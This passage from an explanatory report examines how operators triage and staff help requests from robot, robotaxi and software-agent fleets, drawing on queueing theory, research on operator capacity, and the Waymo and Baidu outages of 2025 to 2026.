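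Finding the best plan for the whole fleet means considering every combination of robot states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. The Whittle index avoids this by considering one robot at a time. A robot's index is the hypothetical fee per step of an operator's time at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would be equally good, so it measures how much help is worth for that robot at that moment. The operators go to the robots with the highest indices.

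This requires that raising the fee never makes help worthwhile where it was not before. The condition held in 940 to 999 of 1,000 randomly generated problems, depending on how much weight the calculation gave to the future.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index method performed within 13% of the best possible plan. It also beat the simpler methods in larger fleets. The worst of these sent operators only to stuck robots, chosen at random. C.U.R. also puts stuck robots first, but it lets spare operators help other robots, so the two findings are compatible.

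The index is also quick to use. With nine robots and three operators, choosing by index took about two millionths of a second, compared with about a minute for a method that looked two steps ahead. The company can add a robot without recalculating the other robots' indices.

Helping early looked effective partly because these robots were unreliable. In one of the two kinds of terrain, a working robot had a 20% to 50% chance of getting stuck at each step, while a robot under an operator's control never got stuck. If agents fail on one task in a hundred, an operator who steps in early will mostly help agents that would have succeeded without help.

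The method also needs the probabilities of success and failure in advance. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) describes another approach, which requires the duration of each task with and without help. A company can estimate such numbers more easily for delivery robots on familiar streets than for agents that do a different job every hour.

### When one request changes the value of another

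Smith's rule and the Whittle index both score each agent without considering the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) proved in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that no such score can always pick the right request when software agents share one person. In their model, each agent is missing one piece of information and can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer.

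Their proof uses three agents. A is the most urgent and has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. C is the least urgent and can get its answer only from the person.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with B. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for starting with A. A will probably find its own answer while the person helps B, which leaves the person free to help C.

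Wang and colleagues' solution is to calculate what each pair of agents costs each other by sharing a person:

price of sharing = V₁₂ − V₁ − V₂

V₁₂ is the lowest expected cost for two agents that share one person, and V₁ and V₂ are the costs if each agent had its own person. For example, suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 per period, so sharing raises the expected cost by 2. The software adds up these increases for all pairs and chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total.

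Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method cost 0.07% more on average than the best possible plan. Ignoring the prices cost 1.24% more, always asking the person cost 31% more, and searching once before asking cost 43% more. In small groups, then, most of the benefit comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking, and an imperfect score for each agent does little harm. The prices matter more in large groups. With 48 tasks, using them cut costs by 12% compared with ignoring them.

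The team also ran the method with language-model agents that made purchasing decisions in groups of four. When searching was expensive, the method cost 11% less than the version without prices if the person was rarely available, and the same if the person was always available. The results varied a lot between groups, and the "person" was a script that always gave the correct answer.

An agent in this model can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. In one worked example, this option lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75%. Agents asked earlier because they could withdraw the question later. A company that adds a "withdraw" function to save its operators' time may therefore give them more questions to answer, even if the work as a whole goes better.

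Answering one request can also change how far the person is from the other robots. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studied farm robots that get stuck between rows of crops until a person walks over and frees them. The software plans a route that balances the benefit of freeing each robot against the walking time, sends the person to the first robot on the route, and then plans again.

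In simulations with six unreliable robots, the job took 906 time steps on average with the planned route. Always going to the nearest stuck robot took 929, and always going to the robot with the highest immediate payoff took 1,190. Planning therefore saved little time over the simple "nearest first" rule, and the robots waited longer under the planned route.

For someone who supervises software agents, recalling what a project is about takes the place of walking. It may therefore be better to answer two questions about the same codebase in a row, even if a slightly more urgent one is waiting elsewhere. This extrapolates from the farm simulations, but a company could check it by measuring how long its staff take to answer a question after switching projects.

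### Copying an operator's own choices

All these methods need someone to put numbers on delays and failures. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the ranking from the operator instead. They reasoned that a person can make good choices while watching four robots but not 12, so the software should learn from the person's choices with four and take over the choosing with 12.

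The software assumes that the person gives each robot an unspoken score, φ, and chooses robot i with probability

P(i) = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

A small neural network learns scores that make the person's actual choices as likely as possible. It compares robots with each other. If a person helps one robot, a simpler program might treat the other three as needing no help, when they were only less urgent. In a simulation with 12 robots, the comparative method matched the true first choice 79% of the time, and the simpler one 32% of the time.

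Twelve people then tried the software in a video-game environment, where each guided 12 simulated robots past hazards. They did significantly better when the software moved them to a new robot every 15 time steps than when they chose for themselves. In a pilot study, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

The approach would be easy to try with software agents, because a company can record which request its staff open first when only a few are waiting. But a model trained on those choices learns people's habits along with their judgement. If engineers tend to leave long, tedious reviews until last, the model will rank those reviews last too.

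### Whether people should follow the machine's order

Even a perfect ranking could be harmful if people work badly when software tells them what to do next. Research groups at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Participants' main task was to look for victims through the robots' cameras, but they also fixed robots that broke down. In an open queue, they could see all the broken robots and pick one. In a forced queue, they saw one at a time and had to deal with it before seeing the next.

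Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe two experiments in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. In the first, all faults were equally hard to fix, so the order of repair should not have mattered. People still reached victims sooner with the open queue than with one that forced them to handle faults in order of arrival. The researchers suggest that people lose track of the wider situation when software moves them from robot to robot, or that the software's order conflicts with their own plans.

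In the second experiment, some faults took longer to fix than others, and 30 people each supervised eight robots under three kinds of queue.

| Queue | Faults fixed | Victims missed | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 17.8 | 15 | 1.1 |
| Forced, shortest job first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Forced, order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 | 2.0 |

People with the open queue fixed the most faults but missed the most victims, probably because the list of broken robots drew their attention away from the cameras. They also reported the most frustration. "Shortest job first" was not the worst on any of these measures. People who had to take requests in order of arrival missed the fewest victims, but they also made the fewest repairs and the most false marks.

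*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) then tested an unreliable queue. Forty-eight people used either an open queue or "shortest job first", and the system reported either 90% or 50% of the faults. With the open queue, people fixed more faults at 90% reporting than at 50%, but missed a larger share of the victims that appeared on camera. With "shortest job first", performance hardly differed between the two reporting levels. The earlier *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) also found that the two queues performed equally well overall.

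"Unreliable" here meant that some faults never reached the queue. Those that did were still in the right order, so the result doesn't show that people cope when the machine puts requests in the wrong order. The closest thing to a test of bad ordering is the forced queue in order of arrival, which ignored how long each repair would take and led to fewer repairs. How people respond when a queue puts a trivial request above a serious one is still an open question.

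The agent list in Claude Code is an open queue because it groups sessions by status and lets the person choose which to answer first. The experiments suggest that this works well for clearing requests, but that a long list can distract people from work that no one has requested, which for a software team might include the random audits of finished tasks.

### Why ROHE is a poor measure of safety

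A fleet scores higher on ROHE when it completes more tasks with less help. This measure suits warehouse picking, where the worst outcome is often a dropped item, but it can lead to the wrong ranking when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest.

Suppose a company tries two rankings with the same agents and staff. Under the first, the agents complete 900 tasks with 10 hours of help, and one of them permanently deletes a customer's data. Under the second, operators spend two more hours checking agents that have access to customer data, and the agents complete 950 tasks with 12 hours of help and no serious failures. Without the staffing ratio, which is the same in both cases, the ROHE scores are 900 / (1 + 10) = 82 and 950 / (1 + 12) = 73. The first ranking scores higher, even though its agents completed fewer tasks and one of them deleted a customer's data.

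If each completed task scores 1 and each failure scores 0, losing a customer's data counts the same as failing to format a table. A company could subtract a large penalty for severe harm, but a short trial might not include any. If a ranking causes an average of one disaster per 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in a trial of 10,000 tasks.

Another problem with dividing by human time is that a fleet can score well by using little of it, even if the fleet achieves little. Early in one of Hoque and colleagues' simulations, a ranking based only on uncertainty got a high ROHE on the cube task with very few successes. They mention reducing constraint violations as an alternative objective for safety-critical work. A company could also set a limit on expected severe harm and use ROHE only to choose between rankings that stay within it.

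### A ranking for software agents

A ranking for software agents can start from Smith's rule, but it must also handle losses from waiting that do not grow steadily. The proposed order below draws on the research above, but only its last step has a mathematical proof.

1. **Pause every agent that can wait safely.** Software can do this before anyone looks at the queue, and a paused agent does no further damage.
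2. **Serve requests where harm continues during the wait.** Among these, harm that nobody can reverse comes first.
3. **Serve requests that are about to miss a deadline.** The relevant time is the latest moment at which an operator can start and still finish.
4. **Rank everything else by delay cost divided by handling time.**

Suppose four requests are waiting for one operator:

| Request | What happens while it waits | Deadline | Handling time |
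|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a job that is sending customers duplicate emails | More emails go out | none | 2 minutes |
| Say which date format a report should use | The agent is idle | none | 1 minute |
| Review a fix for the next release | Nothing, until the deadline | in 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Give permission to delete old customer records | The agent is paused | none | 15 minutes |

The emails come first because they cannot be unsent and the agent has no permission to stop the job. The release review must start within ten minutes, which leaves time to answer the question about dates beforehand. The review is finished after 23 minutes, and the request to delete records comes last.

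Deleting customer records is the most dangerous action on the list, but the request can be answered last because the agent is paused and waiting adds no danger. The risk is a careless answer. Severity should therefore determine who answers the request and how much time they get, and it should move a request up the queue only if the harm can happen during the wait. Marking an approval "urgent" because it is risky could cause harm by giving the operator a reason to hurry.

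Yao and Zhang point out that common scheduling algorithms for real-time computing are designed to finish as many tasks as possible before their deadlines, which does not guarantee the best performance for the whole system. Finishing ten trivial requests on time may be worth less than finishing one important one. If an operator can no longer meet a request's deadline, the request should lose the priority that deadline gave it, unless further delay makes things worse.

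Severity and reversibility are the most uncertain inputs. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, notes that no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will remain sound once under way. As with the trigger for asking, a fixed list is safer than the agent's own judgement. The list can set severity by the type of action and the system affected, so that deleting production data rates much higher than editing a file on a test branch.

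Handling times are easier to estimate from records of similar requests. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees had begun building tools to triage agents' requests. Such tools could record how long each kind of request takes and how often the agent resolves it alone.

If every urgent new request interrupts the operator, nothing gets finished, so a minimum working time like Fleet-DAgger's makes sense unless the new request involves continuing harm. Low-ranked requests can also wait forever if more valuable ones keep arriving. Raising a request's delay cost as it ages eventually brings it to the front. If many requests reach the front only because of their age, the company has too few operators for its agents, which a better ranking will not fix.

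## How many agents one operator can cover

Suppose an agent works for 58 minutes before it needs help, and the help takes two minutes. In theory, one operator working without a break could look after 30 agents. In a real fleet, the operator can cover fewer, because requests arrive at irregular intervals and people make more mistakes when they are always busy. Sometimes a single problem also causes a large part of the fleet to need help at once.

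### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one operator can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood calculated it by dividing the time a robot stays active after an instruction by the time the operator spends giving it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, worked with neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. With IT as the interaction time, the estimate is

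Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

While the operator spends two minutes on one robot, 58 / 2 = 29 others can work alone. The 1 is the robot getting help.

This formula assumes that each robot needs attention at the exact moment the operator becomes free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption and added the time a robot spends waiting (WT):

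Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the robots in the example wait three minutes on average, the result falls from 30 to 58 / 5 + 1, or about 12. Cummings and Mitchell counted the time a robot waits while the operator works out what it is doing, deals with other robots ahead of it in the queue, or has not yet noticed that it needs attention. In their simulation of drones, waiting cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Waiting cut the prediction by 36% even when the drones went ahead unless the operator objected.

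A help request shortens the last kind of wait, since the operator no longer has to spot the problem.

Experiments suggest that one operator can handle roughly ten vehicles at most when each needs regular attention. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people steer 4, 8 or 12 simulated search-and-rescue robots and look for victims through the robots' cameras. Performance improved from four robots to eight but fell at 12. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, performance fell on three measures, and participants knew less about what was going on.

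These counts do not apply to other fleets. A car that needs ten seconds of help a day takes far less attention than a missile that needs a new target every few minutes. Fleets are easier to compare by utilisation, the share of an operator's time spent handling requests. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops significantly once utilisation passes about 70%, and suggested using that figure to plan staffing. Applying it to the example reduces the number of agents from 30 to 21.

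The 70% figure is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it is thin. An experiment with only three fleet sizes cannot locate a threshold precisely, and the participants did military work under time pressure. Utilisation also measures how long people are busy, not how hard they are thinking. An operator who spends 60% of a shift reviewing unfamiliar code may be closer to the limit than one who spends 80% of it confirming that a car is empty. Very low utilisation also causes errors, because operators get bored. A company would do better to plot its own operators' error rates against their utilisation and see where errors start to rise.

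### Queues and shared pools

Even operators who never make mistakes need some slack to keep waiting times down. Suppose each agent sends one request an hour, at random times, and a request takes two minutes on average. An operator with 20 agents gets 40 minutes of work an hour and is busy 67% of the time. With 27 agents, the operator is busy 90% of the time.

Let ρ be utilisation and s the average handling time. If requests arrive independently and handling times vary in the standard way that queueing theory assumes (an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones), the average wait is

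wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of requests already in the system when a new one arrives. Over a long period, the queue must grow from n requests to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back. Having n + 1 requests is therefore ρ times as likely as having n, which makes the average ρ / (1 − ρ). At 67% utilisation, a new request has an average of two others ahead of it and waits an average of 4 minutes. At 90%, it has nine ahead of it and waits 18 minutes. Adding seven agents to the operator's 20 makes the wait more than four times as long.

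The number of agents each operator can cover changes when operators share a queue. Ten operators with 200 agents have the same workload per person as one operator with 20, but a request waits only if all ten are busy.

| Operators | Agents | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 67% | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 27 | 90% | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 67% | 17% | 6 seconds |
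| 10 | 270 | 90% | 67% | 80 seconds |

If each of the ten operators were assigned 20 agents of their own, one operator could have four requests waiting while another had nothing to do. A shared pool avoids this because any free operator can take the next request. Pooling is probably a large part of how Waymo can promise an answer within seconds without employing a person for every few cars.

The table depends on several assumptions, and some matter more than others:

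- **Handling times vary in the standard way.** If every request took exactly two minutes, the wait for one operator with 20 agents would halve to 2 minutes. If nine in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to 6.5.
- **Requests keep coming at the same rate.** An agent that has stopped to wait cannot ask anything new, which slows the queue's growth. If each agent works for an average of an hour after every answer, the wait with 27 agents is about 5 minutes instead of 18. The operator is less overloaded only because more agents are standing idle.
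- **Any operator can take any request.** If the ten operators work as five pairs of specialists, each pair with its own 40 agents, the average wait rises from 6 seconds to 96.
- **Requests arrive independently of each other.**

The third assumption matters when pooling people who supervise coding agents. An engineer who knows a project might answer a question about it in two minutes, while a colleague from the pool needs three because they must first read the background. With 200 agents, that extra minute raises the ten operators' utilisation from 67% to 100%, and the queue never stabilises. Pooling helps only if each request includes enough context for someone new to the project to answer it.

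### When many agents ask at once

Suppose that 60 of the 200 agents send a request at the same moment, perhaps because a service they all use has failed. These requests take 120 minutes of work. The ten operators already spend 67% of their time on normal requests, which leaves the equivalent of 3.3 operators free. They need 120 / 3.3, or about 36 minutes, to clear the backlog.

The burst also delays agents with unrelated problems. If operators answer in order of arrival, a request that comes just after the burst waits about 12 minutes. About 120 normal requests arrive before the backlog is gone, and they wait about 6 minutes on average instead of 6 seconds. A triage rule can prevent this delay for only the most urgent of them.

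If the same ten people covered 270 agents, they would have only one person's worth of spare capacity, and the same burst would take two hours to clear. Yet the average wait on a normal day would be 80 seconds, which a manager could easily accept. A company can therefore learn little from average waits on ordinary days about whether it has enough operators.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers, Smart Cities Dive reported. Traffic lights across the area went dark.

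A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gives the fullest account, in a January filing that answered a judge's questions for the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's robotaxi regulator. The software usually resolves a request by itself, but a car that has asked about a dark traffic light waits until an operator replies. These checks therefore took up an operator's time even when the operator had nothing to add, and a late reply could leave a car standing at a junction.

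Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company says they had no notable problems for the first few hours. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and the operators fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had started recalling some cars at around 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

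In all, Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. In its summary of the hearing, it also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

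A two-minute stop can be harmless or serious depending on where it happens. The SFCTA reports that stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The line for reporting blocked roads was therefore overloaded too. The mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

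### Why the operators fell behind

Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests its operators received or how long they took to answer them, but a rough calculation suggests that the average workload was not the problem. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 640 an hour over 11 hours. If every crossing had produced a request, and if Waymo already had the 70 operators on duty that it reported two months later, each would have received about nine short questions an hour, which is a manageable number.

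Several things could have made the real load much heavier. The requests were concentrated in the evening, and the same operators also served other cities. Only operators certified for a given type of request could answer it. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent other kinds of requests, which take longer to handle.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered another possible explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle, and he warned that this can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Telling the second car in a line to proceed achieves nothing until the first one moves, and a system that treats each car separately may not detect that one is blocking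 another. Smith labelled these points as speculation, and Waymo has neither confirmed nor denied them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. This seems right but incomplete. The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but the design assumed that an operator would be free. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, whose experiments produced the 70% figure, concluded that regulators need to set rules for remote operations.

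### How Waymo made its cars ask less

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to operators. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there take this into account when they reach a dark traffic signal. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars no longer need to contact an operator at these junctions during a regionwide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals spike. According to the SFCTA, Waymo has also created a triage system for operational problems.

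The remedy makes sense because all those requests had the same cause. Hundreds of cars sent requests about separate junctions, but the district-wide power outage was relevant to every answer. Hiring enough operators to answer each car separately would have cost far more and left most of them idle on other days.

However, the update removes a human check, and outsiders cannot judge how useful that check was. The requests mostly wasted time if operators told the cars to proceed 999 times in 1,000, but if they told one car in 20 to hold back, the update has made dark junctions riskier. Senator Markey had asked the companies how often an operator's input changes a vehicle's plan, which would help settle this, but Waymo declined to say. Any company that runs agents can collect the same figure for each type of request and use it to decide which types to drop.

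The update also addresses only one cause. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

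### The Wuhan stall

A bigger stoppage hit Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Its cars, which number more than 1,000 in the city, began stopping in the middle of roads at 8:57 pm (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). There were minor collisions but no injuries.

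A commentary in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made them stop in place. Baidu has not confirmed this. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that the company restarted a limited service in the outer districts in August but had still not published the cause in September.

If the commentary is right, more operators would not have helped, because the failure cut off the cars from their operators when every affected car needed help. In an account repeated by FintecDaily, one passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, waited ten, and then pressed an emergency button. A customer service worker told the passenger there was a network fault.

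China suspended its robotaxi authorisations for several months and had restored them by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026). S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* reports that the government has also drafted a mandatory safety standard, planned for July 2027, that requires automated vehicles to carry out risk-reducing manoeuvres independently. According to the Chinese commentary, the draft requires a car to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

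### What a ratio of operators to vehicles means

Waymo's 70 operators for 3,000 cars work out to about 43 cars per person. Operators only answer requests from a shared pool, so no one is watching 43 cars at once. Not all 3,000 cars are on the road at the same time, and the 70 operators include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police.

The published figures limit how much help the cars can get. Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or roughly 2,400 an hour. Seventy people working without a pause have 4,200 minutes an hour, so they can spend at most about 106 seconds on each ride on average. At 70% utilisation the limit is 74 seconds. The true average could be far lower.

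Without the request rate, nobody outside the company can say more than that. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Waymo's letter also classes the operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, though it gives both numbers needed to calculate one. In January 2026, Waymo's lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission that the number of stops during the power cut was confidential too, according to the transcript of the commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo released the number three weeks later.

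The companies have reasons for caution, since rivals could learn from these figures and a raw count of requests can mislead. Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The drop shows that the cars improved at this task, but not whether the total workload rose or fell. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time but does not give the rate.

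Some governments limit how many vehicles one operator can supervise. China's December 2023 guidelines let each remote operator monitor up to three fully driverless taxis, according to IoT World Today's *China Reveals Self-Driving Vehicles Safety Guidelines*. In the United States, the federal rule for small drones (section 107.35 of the aviation regulations) has long limited a pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the regulator grants a waiver. Drone light show companies use such waivers to fly hundreds of aircraft with one pilot. One pilot is enough because the drones follow a fixed plan and the pilot's main task is to stop the show if something goes wrong.

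Permitted and actual ratios range from one to several hundred vehicles per operator, mostly because the operator's job differs. A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, and it suits fleets where people watch the vehicles continuously. It doesn't suit a pool of operators who answer requests, because their workload also depends on how often each vehicle requests help. Three cars that request it constantly can overload an operator, while 100 that seldom do may not. A limit on waiting times would work better, provided it also applied on the worst days. California already has one for emergency services that call a robotaxi company. A member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors said the limit is 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes that one dispatcher spent on hold.

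### Load shedding and safe states

When requests exceed the operators' capacity, a company can reduce the load by running fewer agents. This resembles load shedding, in which power companies cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In a letter in the set that opens with Interiano, Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are across centres in real time. If they get too busy, it can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more operators or move sessions to another centre.

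The longer requests arrive faster than operators can answer them, the longer each new request waits. In the earlier example of ten operators and 200 agents, suppose a change in conditions makes each agent ask for help twice an hour instead of once. The operators then receive 400 requests an hour but can answer only 300, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After 15 minutes, 25 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach an operator. After an hour, 100 are waiting and the delay is 20 minutes.

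If the company pauses half the agents, new requests fall to 200 an hour and the backlog shrinks by 100 an hour. Clearing the backlog then takes as long as the company waited to act, so a company that waited an hour needs another hour to recover. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. Its incident manager told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. A company with that protocol can still act earlier by refusing new rides while its cars finish the current ones.

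Load shedding works only if the paused agents can wait safely. Motional and Nuro both say their cars bring themselves to a safe state if they lose their connection, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over. But pulling over takes time and road space, and after a power cut hundreds of cars may need to do it on the same few streets.

Smith has argued for years that engineering standards should set a minimum for what counts as safe. In his view, a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably not highly automated. The cars that ran out of power on 4 July show another weakness, that a safe state may not last. A stationary electric car with its computers running drains its battery, and then it has to be towed because an operator's answer can no longer get it moving.

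### Software agents that stop together

Software agents are at least as likely as cars to ask for help at the same time, because they share more. Hundreds may use the same model, log in through the same service and run the same tests. Three kinds of shared failure each need different preparation.

A new model version can make agents request help more often. If each agent goes from one request an hour to one and a half, the ten operators with 200 agents go from 67% to 100% busy on the day of the switch, even though nothing has broken and each request may look reasonable. A company can catch this by moving a few agents to the new version first and measuring how often they request help.

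When a shared login expires and 60 agents stop, the operators receive 60 requests that one action can resolve. Software that groups requests by cause turns two hours of work into a few minutes, much as Waymo's blackout marker did. But the software should not treat identically worded requests as having the same answer. If 60 agents ask whether to retry a payment after a network error, some of the payments may already have gone through, and a blanket "yes" would charge those customers twice. The operator should look at several cases before replying to the group, and the reply should cover only that incident.

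The outage can also stop agents from asking for help, because an agent whose model provider is offline cannot describe its problem or decide to stop. To avoid ending up like the passengers in Wuhan, the company needs a program that can detect silent agents, pause them and alert a person without using the model, and preferably without using the same cloud provider.

Pausing a software agent is usually much cheaper than stopping a car in traffic. The company can save the agent's work, free the computer it was using and resume hours later, and no ambulance is waiting behind it. An organisation can use this to run with fewer operators than a taxi company would need, so long as its agents really can wait. In several situations they cannot:

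- The agent is partway through a change that must be completed or reversed, such as moving customer accounts between two databases.
- It holds a lock that stops other programs from using a file or a table. Other agents then stop as well, and they may send requests that hide the real cause, much like robotaxis that block each other.
- It is responding to something that continues without it, such as a cyberattack or a service failure.
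- A customer or a deadline is waiting for the result.
- The work goes out of date. A code change that waits for a week may conflict with everything that colleagues have merged since.

The first two problems have a technical solution. The developer defines points where the agent may stop, and an agent told to pause can finish or undo its current step first. Locks can expire after a set time. The company needs to reserve some operators for live incidents and deadlines, because pausing the agent does not protect anything in those cases.

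A company also needs a plan for restarting paused agents. If 200 resume in the same minute, many will run into expired logins or changed files, and the operators will face a new burst of requests just after clearing the last one. Waymo brought its cars back in waves, and a company can do the same with its agents, waiting after each group until the number of requests returns to normal.

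## What the operator sees, and what the agent does with the answer

A request that reaches the front of the queue goes to an operator who was not watching the robot that sent it. A Waymo operator may have spent the previous minute looking at a street in another city. To give a useful answer, the operator has to work out where the car is, what is going on around it and what will probably happen next.

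### Catching up with the scene

Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies a three-level model of it to remote operators, in which each level depends on the one before. For example, the operator perceives a pedestrian, understands that the pedestrian is crossing the lane the vehicle needs, and predicts what the pedestrian will do next. A remote operator depends on cameras, a network and a screen, while someone in the driver's seat can look around. The paper cites earlier research in which people watching through video had trouble orienting themselves and identifying objects.

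*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which drivers needed 7 to 20 seconds to reconstruct the layout of traffic, 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds, about 8 seconds to pick out hazards, and about 12 seconds to feel ready to take over. A remote operator might need longer because the view is poorer, or less time if the question concerns only one part of the scene.

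People can also respond before they understand. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. In another study it cites, drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers who had to accept or override a car's suggestion took no more than 3.5 seconds on average to decide.

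Waymo's exchange takes seconds on average, from request to answer. If the figures for drivers also apply to remote operators, Waymo's operators often answer before they could have understood the full scene. That is reasonable when the question is about the one thing that matters, such as which lane the cones close, but risky when the right answer depends on something the question leaves out.

The operator has to catch up after every switch, and the business case for teleoperation depends on switching. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites an expert who stressed that teleoperation pays only if operators use the time between requests for other work, such as monitoring the fleet.

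In *Attune*, Zhou (2026) recorded operators' eye movements as they watched several robots, then asked them to explain why their gaze had shifted. The patterns varied between people, so an alert that draws one operator to a robot may not work as well on another. Eye movements show when an operator's attention moved, but the operator may take much longer to understand what they are looking at.

When an operator supervises software agents, catching up on the background can take most of the time spent on a question. Suppose an operator reads for three minutes and then needs one minute to answer. Four questions that alternate between two projects take 16 minutes. If the operator answers both questions about one project before starting on the other, and rereads for only 30 seconds before each second question, the total falls to 11 minutes. A quicker "approve" button would save a few seconds. A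 good summary that cut the reading from three minutes to one would halve the time for a single question.

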